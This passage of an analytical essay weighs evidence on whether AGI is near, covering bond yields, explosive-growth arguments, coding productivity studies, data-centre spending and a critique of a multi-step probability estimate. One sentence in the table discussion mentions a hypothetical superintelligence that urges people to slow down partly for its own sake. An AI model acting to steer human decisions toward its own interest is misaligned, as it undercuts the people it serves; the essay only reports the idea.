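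But AI probably caused only part of that rise. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent increase in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth. A fifth of the past year's increase in the real yield is about 0.2 points, which corresponds to a 2% chance of AGI in the example above.

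Companies' borrowing to build data centres can also push rates up, whether or not AGI ever comes. By mid-August 2026, firms such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds that year, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025 (Robertson, 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). Governments were borrowing heavily too, and the American deficit was heading for about 6% of national income. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames the deficit for higher rates. When shares in AI companies fell in early November over fears of tighter rules for data centres, long-term yields hardly moved. That is only a week's evidence, but it counts against AI being the main cause.

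### Yields that fall when better models appear

A more direct test is to look at how bond yields move when AI news arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, updated July 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell around these dates, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors took each release as a sign that explosive growth or extinction was closer.

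To test whether the fall in yields could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, the fall was statistically significant within 15 trading days of a release but not within 30. They also separated the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that had brought the date closer.

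Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, used dates of this kind to study the natural real rate, the rate that should prevail once temporary disturbances have passed. Estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI releases, so news about AI does not explain the rise. They call the rise a puzzle and acknowledge that they may have picked the wrong events.

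A simple version of the Ramsey rule implies that the average release lowered investors' forecast of annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. Across 30 releases that adds up to almost 1.5 points, and it is hard to believe that investors would lower their forecasts that much while watching AI improve. Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider other explanations, most of which involve who gains from AI.

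In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI enriches people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose wages. An accountant who fears losing their job to AI will save more, even if the economy is about to boom. Or the gains may go to rich people, who save a large share of what they get. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Lustig and Paron, suggests instead that growth would make government bonds safer by making the debt easier to repay. If so, the cost of insuring against an American default should have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in it.

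Chow and colleagues anticipated the objection about inequality. They argued that rich investors have the most influence on prices, so rates should rise even if only a minority expects to become extremely wealthy, and that growth of 30% a year would be impossible without benefits throughout the economy. The first reply assumes that the people who become wealthy are the ones whose saving sets the price of bonds, which is not the case in Maresca's model. The second reply is plausible for goods, since somebody has to buy them, but most of the income could still go to the owners of the machines.

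Economists disagree about which way rates should move. As Blockworks points out, Maresca has also written a paper that predicts higher rates, because people would rush to invest before AI replaced their labour. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth consists of new products, such as cures for diseases that are now fatal, people may save to afford them later. This weakens the inference from low rates to slow growth. It does not help someone who expects extinction, because no one would survive to benefit from the saving.

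### Wrong markets and unprofitable bets

Investors may also be mistaken. One online forum commenter argued that the institutions large enough to move prices mostly do not think about when AGI will arrive, so prices would be the same whether it was five years away or twenty. Chow and colleagues doubt that investors would overlook something so valuable. They estimated that if the 45% forecast in the table was right, people could make at least $1 trillion by betting against long-term American government bonds.

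They also describe investors working out a secret. After the United States announced its hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose by 461%, though nobody had said publicly that the bombs used lithium. But those investors had to identify a metal used in a bomb that already existed. It is harder to judge when someone will build a machine unlike any before it, and investors have no record of getting such judgments right.

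Anyone who bet at the end of 2022 that real rates would rise would have done well. The 30-year real rate has since risen by about 1.4 percentage points, enough to cut the price of a typical fund of long inflation-linked bonds by roughly 28%. This doesn't show that the bettor was right about AGI, since deficits may have caused most of the rise.

Even investors who are right that AGI is near may be unable to profit. A fund that bets on rising interest rates can run out of money if rates fall first. If extinction came without warning, the bet would never pay off. If AGI instead made everyone rich, the winnings would arrive when people needed them least, since eight years of 30% growth would make incomes about eight times as high. The bet therefore pays best if other investors change their minds well before AGI arrives. Chow and colleagues think this would happen, and add that someone who expects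 extinction can borrow cheaply and spend the money now, without waiting for prices to change. But few people can borrow as cheaply as a government, and those who expect AGI soon may not have enough money to move the market.

### From AGI to explosive growth

The interest-rate argument assumes that AGI would make the economy grow extremely fast. The reasoning behind that assumption runs roughly as follows.

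1. An economy produces things with machines and workers. Companies can build more machines, but without more workers to use them, each new machine adds less than the last.
2. An AGI could do the workers' tasks, and companies could make more copies of it by building more computers.
3. Income from these machines would pay for further machines and further AI workers, so returns would no longer diminish.
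4. Some of the AI workers would do research, which would make all the others more productive.
5. So growth would speed up, perhaps to 30% a year or more.

For example, suppose that each year every £100 of equipment run by AI produces £50 of output, its owners reinvest 70% of that output, and 5% of the equipment wears out. The stock of equipment then grows by 35% − 5% = 30% a year. At that rate the economy doubles in about 2.6 years, compared with 35 years at 2% growth. Step 4 speeds up growth further, and in some economic models output becomes infinite in a finite time, which mainly shows that the models leave something out.

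They leave out bottlenecks, which are tasks that AI does not speed up and that everything else depends on. Suppose AI makes 90% of the work in an economy instant and free, but people still have to do the remaining 10% at the old speed. If each product needs all the work in fixed proportions, output can rise to at most ten times its old level. Spread over 20 years, that is growth of about 12% a year. If AI takes over only half the work, output can at most double, which adds 3.5% a year over 20 years.

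Defenders of explosive growth can answer that an AGI, by definition, does the whole range of cognitive tasks, so none of those can be a bottleneck. This is a good reply, but it covers only cognitive tasks. A program that could do every office job would still need a person or a robot to dig the foundations of a power station. A medical trial that follows patients for three years takes three years however clever the researchers are. Better robots could remove some of these limits, and a shortage of labour would be a strong reason to build them, but they would take time to manufacture.

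Economists tend to expect much smaller effects. In a 2023 survey of European economists that Chow and colleagues cite, 64% thought AI would raise world growth to between 4 and 6% over the next decade, though many of them commented that the rise would be smaller than that. The other 36% expected no change.

If the economists are right, an investor could be certain that AGI was coming and still accept an ordinary interest rate. Under the Ramsey rule, a rise in growth from 2% to 4% would add only two percentage points to real rates, which would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a large deficit. Low rates are therefore evidence against near AGI and explosive growth together, but someone could still believe that AGI is near if they didn't expect explosive growth.

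Slow growth today is even weaker evidence. An investment manager whom Robertson quotes put American growth in August 2026 at 1.5 to 2%. If AGI arrives at the end of 2028, it cannot have raised output in 2026, though the systems leading up to it might have raised it slightly. Slow growth in 2035, after seven years of supposed AGI, would mean either that bottlenecks were severe or that the machine could not do what people do.

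### More code, but not many more releases

Programming is the best place to look for early effects, because AI is good at it and companies have quickly adopted AI for this work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

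That is a large effect, but it is harder to interpret because developers ordered to submit twice as many changes can split their work into smaller pieces. The stable rate of reversals suggests that the code was not obviously worse, though it does not show that customers got twice as much useful software.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not increase to match.

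Bottlenecks could account for the difference. If writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, the release takes

0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of the time it used to, and a team can produce 30% more releases. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code, and testing it with users. Downloads are limited in another way, since people with twice as many apps to choose from do not have twice as many hours to use them.

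These findings count against the claim that the AI tools in the studies were already AGI. A machine that could do a software company's whole range of cognitive work would also review the code and choose the product, unless people didn't let it. We can infer much less from the findings about 2028. The remaining work might be beyond AI for decades, or a better model might take over reviewing next year, and releases could then increase sharply even if AI got no better at writing code.

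### Whether institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They think that people and organisations, more than capability, will determine how fast the effects come. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes.

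On this view, a normal-looking economy is weak evidence of what machines can do. Someone could accept this whole view and still expect AGI in 2028, with most of the economic effects in the 2030s and 2040s.

The main objection is that AGI might not have to wait for existing organisations to adapt. Earlier technologies needed people to learn how to use them, whereas an AGI could learn the job itself. A new company staffed almost entirely by AI would have no old procedures to rewrite, and could take customers from slower rivals. This seems likely in software or advertising, but less so in hospitals, courts and power grids, where a newcomer needs licences and public trust. The effects would therefore probably be very uneven.

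Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does at tasks with checkable answers and how well it does at open-ended ones. This claim about capability bears directly on whether AGI is near. If the gap persists, slow adoption may partly be a sensible response to machines that cannot yet do the work.

### Spending as if AGI were near

One economic sign, investment in AI data centres, looks the way believers in near AGI would predict. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates* reports that the five largest investors in these centres (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) spent $200 billion on capital projects in 2024, and that forecasts for 2027 approach $1 trillion. That would be nearly a fifth of all private investment in the American economy, which is about $5.5 trillion a year.

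Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put capital spending by the five largest American technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, with a forecast of roughly double that in 2026. They argue that the firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match, and infer that the firms expect AI to produce a productivity boom, though a very uncertain one. Executives who spend this much are in effect making the opposite bet from investors who lend to the government for 30 years at 3%.

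The executives and the bond buyers could both be acting reasonably. A company might spend $1 trillion for a 10% chance of profits worth $20 trillion, while a bond buyer who put the chance at 10% too would ask for less than one extra percentage point of interest. The executives know more about unreleased models than most bond buyers do, but they have stronger incentives to be optimistic, and each may be spending mainly because they fear a rival will get ahead.

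The spending would also make sense if AI became a very profitable product without reaching AGI, since a data centre that could run an AGI can also run chatbots and coding tools for paying customers.

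## Case three: multiplying the steps that AGI would require

A world full of AGIs would need more than data centres. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, list ten events that they think must all happen for "transformative AGI" to arrive by 2043. They estimate the probability of each, multiply the ten estimates, and get 0.4%.

They think AGI is possible. The same method gives a 41% chance by 2100, and Sanders has guessed about 3% by 2053. They also expect "stunning advancements" in AI within the 20 years. Their low figure depends on an early deadline and an unusually demanding target.

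### Ten steps and their product

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, and its target comes from that contest. They use "transformative AGI" to mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. A machine that did every job very well for $1,000 an hour would not count. Neither would one that ran a company but hired people for the manual work, because people would still be doing that work.

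The multiplication uses a standard rule of probability. For steps A, B, C and so on,

P(A and B and C ...) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × ...

so the estimate for each step has to assume that all the earlier ones succeeded. The first three columns below follow the paper's figures, and the last shows what the final answer would be if that one step were certain and the other nine stayed the same.

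| Step | Probability | Product so far | Answer if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% | 0.67% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% | 1.00% |
| An hour of human-equivalent work costs under $25 | 16% | 3.84% | 2.50% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.30% | 0.67% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.06% | 0.87% |
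| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% | 0.57% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% | 0.44% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% | 0.57% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% | 0.44% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% | 0.42% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagine an odd kind of AI-caused delay, in which an expensive superintelligence warns people to slow down for their own good and its own.

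The estimates for running cost and learning speed lower the final probability the most. If we put both at 80%, it rises tenfold, to 4.0%. If we instead remove all risk from war and regulation, it only doubles, to 0.8%. Someone who disagrees with the paper would therefore do better to focus on what an AGI would cost to run than on pandemics.

### Where the 16% comes from

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a human brain does 10^20 to 10^21 useful calculations per second. The brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, so that is at least a million calculations per second for each one. They do not claim that an AGI has to imitate neurons, and they allow for early AGIs needing anything from 10^16 to 10^25 calculations per second. But the brain figure is in the middle of that range, so it largely determines the expected cost. They conclude that hardware and software together would have to improve by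 a factor of at least 100,000.

The brain figure is very uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom used a simple model of a neuron that requires 1,000 calculations per second. By that model, a whole brain would require fewer than 10^14 calculations per second, about a million times lower than the brain figure used here.

A critic tested the estimate on self-driving cars. Driving uses sight, prediction, planning and control, so it probably occupies at least 1% of a brain, which by this estimate would be 10^18 calculations per second. The cars of 2023 ran on about 10^14. Sanders called this an excellent argument but was reluctant to change the estimate. He pointed out that the cars still struggled with heavy snow, crowded car parks and firefighters directing traffic around a fire, and that handling these situations might need far more computing than ordinary driving. It would be surprising, though, if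 it needed 10,000 times as much.

Sanders also said that cutting the brain figure by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. That would raise the final answer to between 0.65% and 0.9%. To get well above 1%, a critic has to dispute several steps or the method itself.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

The best-known failure of this method is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each, and 0.5^6 is about 1.6%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an online essay, explains the error by comparing Silver's figures with prediction markets in late March 2016, when Trump had survived four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, but the markets put Trump's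 chance of the nomination at 75%. Silver later admitted that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports.

The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence that the first forecast was bad than Trump's victory is, because an event with a 2% chance can still happen. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, and Silver's figures for the later stages did not allow for that.

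A forum commenter gave a purer example. A jar contains jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with equal probability. What is the probability that 100 beans drawn from it are all blue? Multiplying one third by itself 100 times gives about 2 × 10^−48. The right answer is one third, because if the first bean is blue, the rest must be too.

AI research is less extreme, but its steps also share causes. Suppose that building AGI is either easy or hard, with equal chance. If it is easy, each of the five technical steps has a 90% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, every step then has a 50% chance, and multiplying five of those gives 3%. But the chance that all five succeed is

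0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5 ≈ 30%,

nearly ten times as much. After four successes we would be almost sure that the problem was easy, and would give the fifth step about 90%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this danger and say they avoided it. For example, their 46% for chips and power is based on the assumption that the world has cheap robots and AGI at $25 an hour, and builds factories and power stations much faster than ours does. Without those assumptions, their figure would have been much lower. They also raised their estimates of some risks, since a world close to transformative AGI might be more prone to war, heavy regulation and engineered pandemics.

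That is a reasonable answer, but some of their estimates still seem to describe the world of 2023. Their estimate of the risk of war depends heavily on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where one company made all the most advanced AI chips. If chip production had already grown greatly, as the earlier step requires, much of it would probably be elsewhere. Sanders accepted this criticism and said they had perhaps relied too much on where factories were at the time. Another critic objected to their estimate of the risk of depression, which they based on a rate of 0.5% a year. If machines were about to do nearly all work cheaply, investors would have strong reasons to keep funding AI even in a slump.

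When a step succeeds matters too. Sanders explained that slow learning is an obstacle mainly if the algorithms arrive late. An AGI invented in 2038 would have only about five years to learn every human job, but one invented in 2028 would have fifteen. A single probability for "algorithms by 2043" doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### Long lists and missing routes

Multiplying even careful estimates tends to give a small number if the list of steps is long enough. People are reluctant to say 98% because it sounds overconfident, but if they give each of ten steps 80%, the result is 11%. Anyone who thinks transformative AGI by 2043 is more likely than not has to give the ten steps an average of more than 93%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated" to be low. They reply that what matters is whether the steps are necessary and the estimates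 fair, and they invite readers to substitute their own figures.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom *Multiple stage fallacy* quotes, goes too far when he calls this way of reasoning "a doomed methodology" that nobody should use. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and ignoring it leads to the opposite error, the conjunction fallacy. Yudkowsky criticized, among other estimates, the blogger jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk answered that businesses often use the method to estimate how many website visitors will become customers, and that it works better than guessing the total directly. He wanted to see more examples before deciding that the method makes forecasts worse.

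The comparison with websites is only partly reassuring. An online shop can count how many people put shoes in a basket and how many then pay, but nobody has data on how often civilisations that invent AGI algorithms go on to build cheap robots.

A more damaging objection is that some of the steps can compensate for each other. Suppose a student sits five exams and wants an above-average total. The chance of beating the average in all five might be 1 in 32, but the student does not need to, because a very good mark in one exam can make up for a poor mark in another. Better algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and clever software for clumsy robots. Sanders replied that the cost step allowed for this by considering a wide range of computing needs. It did, but the list still requires success at every step, even though a good enough algorithm would make massive growth in chip production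 less necessary.

The list also has five ways for progress to go off the rails and none for it to get back on. One critic added three: an international race to build AGI, an expensive superintelligence that supplies the missing scientific ideas, and an economic boom that pours money into AI. If each has a 5% chance of rescuing a project that would otherwise miss the deadline, the chance of at least one rescue is

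1 − 0.95^3 ≈ 14%,

and the final answer rises from 0.4% to over 14%. The 5% is made up, and it may well be too high, because a project that is decades late is hard to rescue. But even 1% for each would raise the answer to about 3%. Sanders conceded that they had not given these routes an explicit probability and that it would be very reasonable to do so. A forecast that can rise eightfold when someone adds three 1% chances is not a secure basis for saying "less than 1%".

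### The technical steps in late 2026

The 60% estimate for algorithms now looks low. Since 2023, models have mastered unfamiliar games and contributed ideas to mathematical problems that experts could not solve. But the step has not yet been met, because nobody has shown a system that can learn nearly any human job and keep improving at it for months.

The evidence on learning is mixed. GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people did, but a game responds to every move immediately, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were more worried about work where feedback is slow, expensive or dangerous. Sanders could not see how a machine would become an excellent swimming instructor by making millions of mistakes with children. It might learn from records of human lessons or from simulated lessons, though neither would be a perfect substitute. The comparison with a human learner also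 leaves out that a trained machine can be copied. Every surgeon has to go through medical school, but machines would need the slow training only once.

Whether AI is cheaper than people depends on the task. Critics pointed out in 2023 that GPT-4 could already write text for far less than $25 an hour. On difficult new problems, the best models can still cost much more than people. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the games cost as much as paying people to play nearly 1,500 of them. The paper's requirement covers nearly all work, including the expensive cases, so it has not been met.

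Robots are the furthest behind, since they still fail at many household tasks. It is unclear whether their software or their hardware is to blame. Sanders argued that it is the hardware, because plenty of intelligent people would gladly steer a robot from home for a dollar an hour, yet hardly any company hires them to. If human control cannot make today's robots worth using, better software may not be enough. The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, since remote control also suffers from delays and a poor sense of touch.

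Investment in chips and power has grown quickly. Whether it is enough depends on how much computing each AGI needs, and estimates of that rely on uncertain estimates of how much computing the brain does.

The most important new evidence is METR's finding that AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. It bears on all five steps. Sanders thought his main disagreement with one critic was about how fast AI would improve itself, and he expected modest gains at first. If AI did half the work of a company with 400 employees, they could do the work of 800, but he did not think this would change much because they would still be short of computing power for experiments. METR's finding supports the critic. It is a strong reason to raise the estimates for algorithms, learning and cost, but it matters less for robots and power stations because people still have to build them.

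### What a weaker definition removes

AGI in the usual sense does not have to be cheap, so the $25 limit disappears. It only has to do cognitive tasks, and a single example would be enough, so neither robots nor a massive expansion of chip production is necessary. Keeping the paper's other figures gives

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.377 ≈ 9%,

where 0.377 is the combined chance of avoiding all five derailments. That is more than 20 times the original answer, without any change in optimism. If the machine only has to learn as well as people do, and not faster, the figure could be as high as 23%. Even this is probably too low, because an easier target would leave more time to recover from a war or a slump. Sanders himself said that AGI by 2043 was "much, much" more likely than transformative AGI.

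The same difference appears if we suppose that AGI arrives by the end of 2028. For transformative AGI, factories would have to build enough capable robots within about two years to do nearly all the world's manual work, which is wildly implausible. But it is implausible because machines would have to do physical work everywhere at human prices, which gives no reason to doubt that a very expensive program in one data centre could do the thinking.
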